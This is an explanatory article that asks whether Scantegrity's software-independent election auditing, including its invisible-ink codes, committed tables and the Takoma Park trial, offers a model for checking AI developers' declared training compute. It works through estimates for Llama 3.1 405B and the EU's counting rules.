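# Checking declared AI training compute without trusted software: does Scantegrity's claim carry over?

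## What does it mean for a count to need no trusted software?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. If 1,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), the run takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute is a rough measure of the scale of training, and some laws impose duties when a model exceeds a set amount.

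Suppose a developer declares that it used 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model. The evidence for this figure is a training log, a record of which chips were busy and perhaps a cloud provider's bill, all produced by software that the developer or its provider runs. An outside auditor may catch honest mistakes by comparing the log with the bill. But a developer that owns its data centre, or has a cooperative provider, could alter the software so that all the records agree on a false figure.

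Several proposals for checking such declarations start from these records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which data centre operators keep a registry of their workloads and use it to show that enough of the available chip-hours (one chip in use or reserved for one hour) went to something other than a large training run. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer that wants to prove it never trained a model above some threshold would have to verify every workload, show that none was part of such a run, and show that the FLOP of all the workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one option in which system software signs the information, and the outside party has to trust that software.

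Voting researchers faced the same problem two decades ago, when many US polling places moved to touchscreen machines that kept no paper record. One answer was Scantegrity, a voting system whose published tally anyone can check by independent calculation without trusting the machines that counted the votes. The voting literature defines "without trusting the machines", which helps in asking whether training compute allows such a check.

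### Detection, not prevention

Rivest and Wack introduced the term "software independence" in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006), a discussion draft for the committee then preparing US guidelines for voting machines. They call a voting system software-independent if an "undetected change or error" in the programs it runs can never lead to a wrong election outcome that is itself "undetectable".

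"Change or error" covers both sabotage and ordinary bugs. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, asks the reader to imagine an adversary who can secretly replace any of the voting software. If that adversary can change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. The adversary need not be a real person, and also represents everything that programmers and testers miss. The definition includes the word "undetected" because officials can deal with known faults by other means.

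The word "undetectable" makes the requirement demanding. The software may fail, and may even report the wrong winner, but evidence of the failure must then be available. Rivest does not count the program's own code as evidence, because it is impossible in practice to establish that a complex program has no bugs that could change the outcome.

Appel and Stark (2020) define "election outcome" as who won, not the exact tally. A scanner that misreads a few hundred ballots in a landslide therefore doesn't change the outcome. An auditor of compute faces a similar choice, because a declaration can give an exact number or only claim that the number is below some threshold. Even large miscounts don't undermine the threshold claim if the true figure is well below the threshold.

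The definition allows for software that goes wrong. Rivest and Wack thought it unrealistic to prevent every fault, given how little money and expert labour elections receive. They cited a voting system that held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be run again. They thought test voting on election day would probably have missed the fault. Confirming that a machine runs the certified version of its software doesn't rule out errors either, since the certified version may contain them. With a good audit, it hardly matters where the software comes from. In a talk, *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence*, Rivest (2025) said that even one of the candidates could supply it.

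Detecting a wrong count is less useful if nobody can then establish the right one, so Rivest and Wack distinguish two forms of software independence. In the strong form, officials can correct the outcome without re-running the election. In the weak form, they can only discover the error. A touchscreen voting machine without paper meets neither definition. Adding a printer whose slips voters can read makes it software-independent, and strongly so if the law accepts those slips as the official ballots.

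A 2022 primary for a county commission seat in DeKalb County, Georgia, illustrates the strong form. According to DeKalb County Voter Registration and Elections' *May 24 Commissioner D2 Analysis* (2022), one candidate had withdrawn, and some of the resulting changes to the machines' configuration were faulty. At 29 precincts, the equipment credited Michelle Long Spears's votes to Marshall Orson and Orson's votes to the withdrawn candidate, and the central server then counted the withdrawn candidate's votes as blank. Observers noticed that Spears had zero votes in many precincts. The machine count put her third, with 3,670 votes to Orson's 5,527. A hand count put her first, with 6,823 votes to Orson's 4,032. The county then applied the known fault to the hand-counted election-day votes and got 3,509 for Orson. The machines had reported 3,524, so the fault explained nearly all of the discrepancy.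 Officials certified the hand count and did not repeat the primary.

For compute, the weak form would let an auditor show that a declared figure of 4 × 10²³ is false. The strong form would also let the auditor work out the true figure.

### Paper ballots as a physical example

The simplest software-independent system uses no cryptography. A voter marks a ballot with a pen, a scanner reads it and gives a first result, and people later read a random sample of the ballots by eye. *Software Independence*, part of VotingWorks' documentation for a voting system, relies on this approach, in which hand-marking involves no software and an audit of the paper can expose a scanner that misreads it. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard et al., 2017) explains that paper suits the purpose because people can read and recount it, it is fairly durable, and it shows signs of tampering.

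The check is usually a risk-limiting audit. Officials set a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept of approving a wrong winner, and keep drawing ballots until the risk falls below it. If the risk stays above the limit, the audit can grow into a full hand count. Georgia set a 5% limit for its audit of the May 2026 primary, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). Rivest estimates that risk-limiting audits often need only 0.1% to 10% of the ballots.

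A count can therefore rest on physical objects and still need no trusted software, so the fact that computing is a physical process inside somebody's building doesn't by itself prevent such a count. The ballot is valuable because the voter makes it before any scanner reads it and knows what it should show, but no one plays that role in a training run.

Even in elections, the advantage shrinks when a machine fills in the paper ballot. Most Texas counties use ballot-marking devices for all voters, according to Verified Voting, which tracks election equipment. Voters rarely check what these machines print, and trusting an unchecked printout means trusting the software that produced it.

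Ballots must also stay in safe custody, and somebody has to look at them. Rivest counts a system as software-independent even if no audit takes place, because the ballots remain available. *Software Independence Revisited* (Rivest and Virza, 2016) expresses the difference with a formula from the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner: "evidence = auditability + auditing". Antrim County, Michigan, had auditable ballots but too little auditing. Its unofficial results in November 2020 misstated some totals by up to several thousand votes, according to *The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident* (Halderman, 2022). A hand count confirmed the certified presidential result, but officials did not recount every contest by hand. According to the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, a few totals stayed wrong. The error affected the outcome of one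 contest, a ballot question on marijuana.

The number of ballots can also be wrong even if every ballot is genuine. Poll workers check voters in on computers called electronic poll books. If these create no paper record at check-in, an auditor cannot tell whether ballots are missing or surplus without trusting the poll books' software for the number of people who voted. Rivest judges such a poll book software-dependent, even when it is used with a sound paper ballot. A compute declaration has the same weakness, because proof that a declared run took 4 × 10²³ FLOP does not show whether the chips also did undeclared work.

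### What still needs trust

Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, put the definition into mathematical form and found gaps in it. They write a voting system as P[S]. S is the software, or more generally whatever nobody should have to rely on. P is the whole system around it: hardware, procedures, poll workers, custody of the ballots. An audit is a function *a* that takes the record of an election E and returns T (accept) or F (reject). In one version of their definition, the system is software-independent if some available audit has the following property for every set of votes, every altered software S′ and every election E′ that runs on it:

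- either the correct software could also have produced the result of E′,
- or the probability that *a*(E′) = F is greater than a chosen value p₀.

Only S varies in this formula, and everything else in P is assumed to behave as it should. The paper uses a toy example to show how much this assumption allows. A trusted official counts the paper ballots in private, compares the total with the scanner's, and announces the result if the two agree. An honest official would catch any wrong result caused by a change to the scanner's software, so the system counts as software-independent, even though a dishonest official could announce any result. Software independence does not specify who must be able to detect a wrong result. "End-to-end verifiable" systems provide a stronger guarantee, since each voter can check his or her own vote and anyone can check the tally.

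This gap matters more for compute than for elections, because the operator of a data centre, whether developer or cloud provider, controls the software, the machines, the building and the staff who would show an auditor round. If S covered only the software, a declaration could meet the definition and still depend entirely on the operator's honesty. For training compute, S therefore has to include everything the operator controls. P then contains only the auditor and any independent witness, meaning a source of evidence about the computing that the operator does not control. The US voting guidelines took a step towards this broader scope in 2021, when version 2.0 named errors in hardware alongside errors in software.

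Jamroga and colleagues also point out that detection always depends on the set of audits considered, and that those audits must be legal and affordable. A forensic method therefore doesn't count if auditors are not allowed to use it. Taken literally, the 2006 wording is also satisfied by a system that rejects every result, because such a system never accepts a wrong outcome.

An audit can raise a false alarm as well as miss an error, so two numbers describe it. Over all possible attacks, ε is the largest chance that the audit rejects a correct outcome, and δ is the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one. An auditor who ignores the evidence and rejects at random with probability p has ε = p and δ = 1 − p, which add up to 1, so a useful audit must achieve ε + δ < 1. Hand-marked ballots with a 5% risk limit give ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, provided that the ballots are secure and only eligible voters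 cast them. An automatic full recount brings both numbers to zero. In an audit of compute, ε is the risk of accusing an honest developer and δ is the risk of passing a false declaration. When measurements are noisy, lowering one risk usually raises the other.

### Fixing a record before anyone checks it

Cryptographic voting systems replace the ballot box with published data, using a few tools that also appear in proposals for auditing compute.

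A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from data. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns a one-line note or a terabyte of logs into 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the logs gives a completely different string. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that documents training jobs, records hashes during training so that a verifier can later detect tampering by comparing them with the files.

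A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data. A developer could write "4 × 10²³ FLOP" next to a long random number, publish the hash of both today and reveal them next year. Anyone could then recompute the hash to check that the figure had not changed. The random number keeps outsiders from discovering the figure early by hashing plausible values until one matches.

A Merkle tree lets a developer commit to many records by publishing a single hash. For 1,048,576 log entries, the developer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains after 20 rounds. Once the root is published, the developer can reveal any one entry along with 20 other hashes. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and check it against the published one, without seeing any other entry.

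A random challenge is an unpredictable choice of what to check, which the auditor makes only after the other side has fixed its records. An operator who knew the selection in advance could make just those records true. In November 2026, a public roll of 20 ten-sided dice determined which ballots were chosen for the first Texas risk-limiting audit, as Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. Pennsylvania officials rolled dice in 2022 to make a 20-digit seed, the number that determines which batches of ballots counties retrieve, according to *Here’s how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026). If a share d of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − d)ⁿ. With 5% of records false, one check has a 5% chance of finding a false record, and 59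 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

All of this protects data from later changes, but it does not show that the data were true to begin with. Rivest and Virza likewise note that publishing an audit trail on a public ledger does not make it complete or accurate. A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one. An election auditor who samples an electronic vote record can compare it with the paper in the ballot box, but an auditor who samples an entry from a training log still needs something to compare it with.

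## How does Scantegrity let anyone check a tally, and what does it still take on trust?

Because officials could commit to false data, Scantegrity gives voters and auditors small parts of the record on paper, which they can later compare with what the officials publish. It is an add-on to optical-scan voting, in which voters fill in ovals on a paper ballot and a scanner reads the marks. The cryptographer David Chaum led the team that developed it, which included Ronald Rivest, who had helped define software independence. *Scantegrity II* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2008) describes the version that Takoma Park, Maryland, used for an election in 2009.

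The check has two parts. A vote is "collected as cast" if the officials' record of it matches what the voter marked. Voters check this for their own ballots. Votes are "counted as collected" if the published totals follow correctly from those records. Anyone can check this, including people who did not vote. Both parts are necessary because the total can be wrong if the records are false or if officials add them up incorrectly.

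### Codes in invisible ink

Each oval on a Scantegrity ballot contains a short random code, such as WT9, in invisible ink. The printer uses one ink for the code and another that looks the same for the background. A special pen darkens only the background, so one stroke reveals the code and leaves a dark mark for the scanner. Voters see only the codes of the candidates they choose. The scanner reads the marks and the ballot's number, but not the codes.

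A voter who wants to check the count copies the code and the ballot number onto a receipt and takes it home. After the polls close, officials publish the codes that voters revealed, listed by ballot number, and the voter looks for a match. The codes are random and differ from ballot to ballot, so the receipt doesn't show anyone else how the person voted. Voters who don't want to check can ignore the codes and vote as usual.

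A match is reassuring only if WT9 stands for the same candidate in the officials' data as on the paper. Print audits test this. A voter may ask for two ballots, choose one to vote on and audit the other. A poll worker stamps the audit ballot so it cannot count as a vote, and the voter or the poll worker then reveals all its codes. After the election, the officials must open every commitment they made about that ballot, and the voter compares the result with the paper. Candidates can also audit ballots before election day, and anyone can audit the blank ones left over. The officials cannot predict which ballots people will pick. The designers recommend printing at least twice as many ballots as there are voters, to allow for audits and spoiled ballots.

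### Four tables and a coin flip

Before the election, several officials enter their shares of a secret number into a computer, which uses the number to generate the codes and four tables, P, Q, R and S. The 2008 paper's example has five ballots and three candidates, Alice, Bob and Carl.

Table P lists the code for each candidate on each ballot. The officials never publish it, because anyone with P and a voter's receipt could look up that voter's choice. Table Q contains the same codes, shuffled within each ballot so that their order doesn't reveal which candidate each code belongs to.

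| Ballot | Alice (P) | Bob (P) | Carl (P) | Order in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | WT9 | 7LH | JNC | 7LH, WT9, JNC |
| 0002 | KMT | TC3 | J3K | J3K, TC3, KMT |
| 0003 | CH7 | 3TW | 9JH | 9JH, CH7, 3TW |
| 0004 | WJL | KWK | H7T | KWK, H7T, WJL |
| 0005 | M39 | LTM | HNN | M39, HNN, LTM |

Table S is a grid with one column per candidate and one cell for each code. It starts empty, and a flag in a cell will later stand for a vote. Table R connects Q to S. It has 15 rows in random order, one for each code. Each row has a Q-pointer to the code's position in Q, an S-pointer to its cell in S, and room for a flag. In row 3, for instance, the Q-pointer leads to J3K, the first code on ballot 0002, and the S-pointer leads to the fourth cell in Carl's column.

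The officials publish a commitment to every code in Q and every pointer in R before anyone votes. This fixes which code counts for which candidate, although nobody else can see the connection yet.

Suppose ballots 0001 and 0003 are votes for Alice, 0002 is for Carl and 0005 is for Bob, while a voter audits 0004. The four voters have revealed the codes WT9, CH7, J3K and LTM. The officials open the commitments to these codes in Q and flag the matching rows of R and cells of S. Anyone can then count the flags in each column of S and compare the totals with the scanners'. Here the flags give two votes for Alice, one for Bob and one for Carl.

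An outsider still needs evidence that the flags in S belong to the codes in Q. If the officials opened both pointers in every row, they would prove it, but they would also reveal how each ballot was marked. They therefore open only one pointer per row, and a public coin flip decides which. Ballot 0004 is an exception: nobody voted on it, so they open everything. Five of the 15 published rows look like this:

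| Row of R | Flag | Q-pointer | S-pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | hidden | Alice, cell 2 |
| 3 | yes | hidden | Carl, cell 4 |
| 5 | yes | ballot 0001, second code | hidden |
| 6 | yes | ballot 0005, third code | hidden |
| 14 | yes | hidden | Alice, cell 5 |

In row 5, the checker sees that the flag belongs to WT9, a code that a voter revealed, but not which candidate the vote went to. In row 3, the checker sees that the flag leads to a flagged cell for Carl, but not which ballot it came from. The checker must also check rows without flags. Row 1 has no flag, so the cell it leads to in Alice's column must be empty.

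Now suppose the officials want to give Bob's only vote to Alice. They leave Bob's cell in S empty and flag cell 2 in Alice's column instead. Row 6 leads to Bob's cell. If they keep that row's flag, revealing the S-pointer would expose them, because a flagged row would lead to an empty cell. If they remove the flag, revealing the Q-pointer would expose them, because the revealed code LTM would have no flag. Row 1 presents the same dilemma. They must set all the flags before the coin flips, so they have a one in four chance of guessing both flips correctly and escaping. With the flips in the paper's example, they would have escaped only by adding a flag in row 1 and keeping the one in row 6.

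This method, called randomized partial checking, comes from Jakobsson, Juels and Rivest's 2002 paper *Making Mix Nets Robust For Electronic Voting By Randomized Partial Checking*. They designed it for mix nets, which are chains of servers that shuffle encrypted messages so that nobody can link a message to its sender. Each server reveals a random part of its work instead of giving a full proof.

The method gives up some privacy. In the example, the open Q-pointers belong to ballots 0001 and 0005, and the only flagged cells without an open pointer are one for Alice and one for Bob. An observer can therefore infer that these two ballots contain one vote for Alice and one for Bob. In a large election, each vote is still hidden among about half of all the votes.

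### The chance of escaping detection

Officials could cheat at the printing stage by putting Alice's code next to Bob's name, or by using the same code twice in one contest. If F of the B printed ballots are fraudulent and people audit A of them at random, the chance of missing every bad ballot is at most (1 − F/B)^A. It is also at most (1 − A/B)^F, which is the tighter limit when auditors check a large share of the ballots. *End-to-End Verifiability for Optical Scan Voting Systems* (Shen, 2008), a master's thesis on the system, gives an example with 2,000 ballots, 1,000 audits and 20 bad ballots. The first formula gives a limit of about 4 in 100,000, and the second gives a limit just below one in a million.

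Chaum and colleagues give a 1/2^k chance that k altered pointers in false tables go undetected, and Shen derives the same figure for k altered flags. Ten changes would then go undetected about once in a thousand attempts.

Later work on mix nets casts doubt on this figure. *Randomized Partial Checking Revisited* (Khazaei and Wikström, 2013) found that several systems, including Scantegrity, lacked a necessary test. The checkers confirmed each opened pointer separately but did not confirm that each led to a different place, so a cheat could replace votes on a large scale and still pass. Anyone can apply the missing test to old election data, and the Scantegrity team reported that no tampering had taken place in its elections.

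Even with the test, a cheat escapes with a chance of 3/4 per changed vote, not the 1/2 that the earlier analysis assumed. A checker notices two pointers leading to the same place only when the coin flips open both, which happens one time in four. In 2014, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt proved in *Formal Analysis of Chaumian Mix Nets with Randomized Partial Checking* that, for the type of mix net they studied, the chance that t or more changes escape is at most (3/4)^t. Some attacks reach that limit. Six changes escape up to 18% of the time, compared with 1.6% under the old formula. It takes 17 changes, rather than seven, to bring the chance of escape below 1%.

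Both results apply to mix nets, and Küsters and colleagues describe Scantegrity's technique only as similar. The results make it unsafe to rely on 1/2^k for tables Q, R and S, but they do not establish (3/4)^k as the exact figure. The difference matters little in elections where a cheat would have to change many votes. At 3/4 per vote, 100 changes would escape detection less than once in a trillion attempts.

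All these figures assume that a cheat can't control the coin flips. If the people who prepare the data can also generate the challenge, they can keep trying new versions until one passes. Khazaei and Wikström calculate that with about 2⁸⁰ attempts, a huge amount of computing, a cheat could change 192 encrypted votes in a mix net. The earlier analysis had put the figure at 80 votes.

### When a receipt does not match

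A voter who reports that their code is missing from the website may have copied it wrongly, or may be lying to discredit the election. The scanner may also have misread the ballot, or someone may have changed the record. The hidden codes help officials distinguish these cases. If a voter chose Alice on ballot 0001 but the website shows Bob's code, 7LH, the voter can report WT9, one of the codes that officials committed to for that ballot. Someone inventing a complaint would have to guess a code they never saw.

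Chaum and colleagues work out when such complaints should cause alarm. With five candidates and 8,000 possible codes, a random guess has a 4/7,999 chance, or about 1 in 2,000, of hitting one of the four unseen codes. On average, 1,000 invented complaints would produce μ = 0.5 hits. The chance of exceeding that average by at least r is at most (μe/r)^r, where e ≈ 2.718. Setting r = 4.5 shows that guessing would produce five or more hits less than 0.5% of the time, so five hits in 1,000 complaints should trigger an investigation. Scanner errors also produce hits, so the threshold has to allow for them. In Shen's example with 100 complaints, it rises from two hits to three if scanners misread one mark in a thousand.

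Officials could evade this test by relabelling a voted ballot as an audited one and publishing all its codes. The voter would see that the vote had disappeared, but would have no hidden code left to report. In the basic design, a poll worker stamps the receipt "Ballot Voted" as proof. Shen, like Chaum and colleagues, also proposes putting two extra codes on each ballot. A voter who casts the ballot sees both codes, whereas a voter who audits it sees only one because the other is destroyed.

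### Does any software have to work?

According to a popular description of Scantegrity, its security "does not require any software to operate correctly". The statement appears to come from a 2008 news article carried by IT World Canada, in which team member Aleks Essex made the narrower claim that a mistake in the software "can't go through the process undetected". The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's page *Scantegrity*, from one of the universities involved, also uses narrower wording, applying the term "software-independent" to the ability to validate an outcome.

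Scantegrity's claim is accurate only in a narrower form, which is that the scanner, the website and the program that generates the tables may all fail, but the failure is likely to leave evidence. People need working software to check thousands of commitments, but they don't need to trust the officials' software. Essex pointed out that the specification is public, so anyone can write a program that follows it.

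Chaum and colleagues list five assumptions behind the integrity of the count, and none of them requires the election's own software to be correct:

- Enough voters check their receipts and audit ballots.
- The commitments bind, so that nobody with realistic computing power can open one to a different value.
- Observers watch the election website, save copies and notice changes.
- The voter registration system works.
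- The auditors do not collude with the election officials.

The number of checks can be small, but Shen adds the condition that a cheat must not be able to guess in advance which receipts voters will check or which ballots they will audit. If officials knew that only supporters of one party looked up their codes, they could alter everyone else's without being caught.

Binding matters because officials could otherwise wait for the coin flip and then open a pointer to whatever value passed.

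The third assumption is needed because every check depends on everyone having the same record. Without saved copies, officials could use the website to show a voter the right code and an auditor false records, or they could replace the codes after the voters had looked.

Scantegrity relies on voter registration, not cryptography, to limit the total number of votes. Real voters can use their receipts to notice that their votes are missing, but nobody holds a receipt for a vote that the officials invented. The officials therefore publish the names of everyone who voted. Anyone adding ballots must then add names as well, and somebody may know that a person on the list stayed at home.

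The warning about collusion matters most for print audits. If the auditors agreed with the officials to choose only correct ballots, the audit would be worthless. Collusion is less of a threat to checks of the published data, because a single honest outsider can download the data and check them.

Shen also assumes that voters use the special pen and mark "none of the above" when they want to leave a contest blank. Otherwise, somebody could add a vote later, and the voter would notice the extra code but could not prove that the mark was new. She further assumes that every printed ballot is either voted or audited, which she admits may be unrealistic.

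Unlike the tally check, ballot secrecy depends on trusted software. The computer that generates table P holds the list of which code belongs to which candidate, and Chaum and colleagues require a special trusted workstation to protect that information. If its software leaked the table, the tally could still pass every check, but anyone with the table and a voter's receipt could learn how that person voted. A leak would also weaken the handling of disputes, because someone making a false complaint could quote a real hidden code. The designers make other assumptions about privacy, including that there are no cameras in the voting booth and that officials control access to the ballot boxes.

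### The Takoma Park election

On November 3, 2009, Takoma Park elected its mayor and six council members with Scantegrity II. Carback, Chaum and colleagues say in *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park* that this was the first binding government election to use an end-to-end verifiable system with ballot privacy. Of the city's 10,934 registered voters, 1,728 cast ballots.

The team combined the new ballots with the published commitments and shuffles of Punchscan, an earlier voting system it had already tested, instead of using the four tables in their 2008 form. Punchscan shuffles the votes twice, and the officials then reveal either the whole first shuffle or the whole second one. Each such test has a 1/2 chance of catching a false tally. The team therefore prepared 40 sets of shuffles for each contest, and auditors checked 20 of them. A false tally that had to pass an independent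 test in each of 20 sets would go undetected about once in a million attempts.

Closing prices of the stocks in the Dow Jones index supplied the random challenges. Nobody in Takoma Park could predict or control them, and anyone could look them up afterwards. The source turned out to be imperfect because exchanges sometimes adjust closing prices later, so two people might compute different challenges.

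Four city officials chose passwords, and the system generated all the secret data from them. The software erased this data from the hard drive after each meeting, but any two officials could have used their passwords to regenerate it and work out which codes belonged to which candidates.

The scanners are an example of software independence in practice. The team installed its own program on two small laptops, and the city relied on the team to deliver the right version. No outside party had reviewed the code, and officials did not check the memory cards against a known fingerprint. Carback and colleagues argue that this did not endanger the count, because the audit would have exposed a manipulated scanner.

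The city's Board of Elections asked two cryptographers, Ben Adida and Filip Zagórski, to audit the published data. Both wrote their own checking programs and made them public. Adida (2009), in *Takoma Park*, explains that his program took a couple of minutes on an ordinary PC to run one stage of the audit for one ward. He wrote it to be easy to read, which made it somewhat slower. He also posted his own recomputed list of codes, so that voters did not have to rely on the official website. On November 9, both auditors confirmed that the tally data were correct. Adida had also found no errors in the data for the unused ballots, for which the team had to reveal every code and every row of the shuffles.

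Lillie Coney of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, audited the printing. She picked about 50 ballots at random during the day, revealed all their codes and kept copies. The codes and candidates on all of them later matched the published data.

Few voters checked their votes. People looked up 81 ballot numbers on the website, about 66 of them (almost 4% of the votes) before the deadline for complaints. *Scantegrity II Mock Election at Takoma Park* (Sherman, 2009) reports that 31% checked online in a mock election the previous April, in which volunteers voted for their favourite tree. Interviews at the real election suggest that the rate was lower partly because quite a few voters did not realise that they could check their votes, or that they had to write down the codes to do so. Postal voters could not check at all, because their ballots lacked the number needed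 to look up the codes.

Carback and colleagues conclude that 66 checks were enough to detect, with high probability, any fraud that would have changed the outcome. A rough calculation supports this for the mayoral race, which Bruce Williams won by 1,000 votes to 664. Changing the winner would have required moving at least 169 of the 1,681 votes, about a tenth. If the 66 people who checked were a random sample, the chance that none of them had an altered vote would be about 0.1%. The case is weaker for some council seats. In Ward 6, where the result was 138 to 61, moving 39 of 199 votes would have changed the winner. If the 66 checks were spread evenly, about eight would have been in that ward, and the chance that none of them found an altered vote would be about 17%.

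Only one voter complained about a code. He had written down a 0 where the website showed an 8, and asked for clearer printing in future. He added that if he were less trusting, he would think he had proof that his vote had been altered. The auditors later confirmed that the published codes matched the commitments, so the team thought an error in the code very unlikely. The team discovered only after printing had begun that a fault in the program that generated the three-digit codes had made them easier to guess, with odds of about 1 in 360 instead of the intended 1 in 1,000. This weakened the protection against false complaints, but did not make it easier to change votes.

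Officials and team members also counted the paper ballots by hand and found votes that the scanners had missed. In the mayoral race, the scanners had counted 972 votes for Williams and 646 for his opponent, Roger Schlegel. The hand count added 48 votes to the total, including two write-ins. Voters had marked these ballots outside the ovals, which Takoma Park law accepts if the intention is clear. The cryptographic audit had passed because the tally matched the marks that the scanners had registered. The city certified the hand count, and the winners stayed the same.

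## How is a figure for training compute produced, and whose software produces it?

The developer calculates the figure for training compute, either from the size of the model and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's AI Act applies to large models, describe both methods.

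Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the inputs for both calculations.

### Counting from the model

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter then needs about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual approximation, in which P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

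training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that its main training run used 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimated compute is therefore 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure the paper gives.

The approximation leaves out some of the work, such as comparing each token with the others in the same stretch of text. This probably explains why NVIDIA, which makes the chips, gives a count about 9% higher in its benchmark for the same model, at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. At that rate, the whole run would take 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

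Many models, such as mixture-of-experts models, pass each token through only some of their parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, therefore counts only those "active" parameters in P. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, an auditor who knew only the total would overestimate its training compute tenfold.

Meta released the finished model, so anyone can count its parameters. Outsiders can't count the training tokens, because a finished model contains no record of how much text was used to train it. Meta could have made the run appear to fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by reporting 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. When a developer keeps its model private, outsiders can't count the parameters either.

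### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the share of that peak rate that the workload achieves (the utilisation). If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer can calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

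In its description of the model, Meta reports 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta reports utilisation. At that rate, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Real training runs fall well short of the peak, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Meta reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%, which gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Average utilisation would have to be about 35% to give the other method's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

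This gap may have ordinary causes. During one 54-day period, the job stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware, and Meta says just over 90% of the time was spent on useful training. Reserved chips sit idle during a restart, and the work done since the last saved copy of the model has to be repeated. The reported hours may also include fine-tuning after the main run, which isn't counted in the 15.6 trillion tokens.

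| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA's count per sequence, for all tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 38–43% utilisation | 4.2–4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at the 16-bit peak rate | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip-hours at the 8-bit peak rate | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

The same run can therefore come out above or below 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. The figures at the peak rates are upper limits on what the chips could have done, and an auditor who knows only the chip-hours can calculate only these limits. To show that the run stayed below 10²⁶, the auditor also needs the utilisation and the number format, which both come from the developer's software.

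A poor guess at utilisation can distort the result badly. The European Commission gives the example of an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100s, and assumes 50% utilisation to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the other method, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that figure, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. *UberWeb* estimates only 5.4 × 10²² FLOP for Llama-3.2-1B, which is about the same size. Either the chips in the Commission's example ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included work that the formula for dense models doesn't cover.

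An auditor can compare the two methods to catch careless mistakes. Meta's largest configuration had 16,384 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days, while the reported chip-hours amount to 78 days on the same number of chips. The two figures agree reasonably well, but they would agree just as well if the developer had reduced the tokens and hours it reported by the same proportion.

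### What the laws ask developers to count

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer additional duties. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields says the notice includes information such as the estimated compute, and may be due before training ends if the developer can foresee crossing the threshold.

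The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers more than the main run. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Where a developer builds a model by merging existing ones, the compute that trained those models counts too. But the guidelines exempt:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
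- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards
- training a parent model whose outputs help to train a smaller one, a technique known as distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

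These exemptions complicate an audit, because the legal figure depends on the purpose of the work as well as its amount. A chip performs the same operations to generate a million pages of text whether or not the developer later publishes them. Even a perfect counter on every chip would therefore not produce the legal figure. Someone would still have to sort the operations by purpose, and for most of them the only evidence of purpose is the developer's own account.

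An estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, "in the providers' best judgement", where "provider" means the company that offers the model, not a cloud provider. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model whose true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The guidelines count operations at every numerical precision equally, so a less demanding 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

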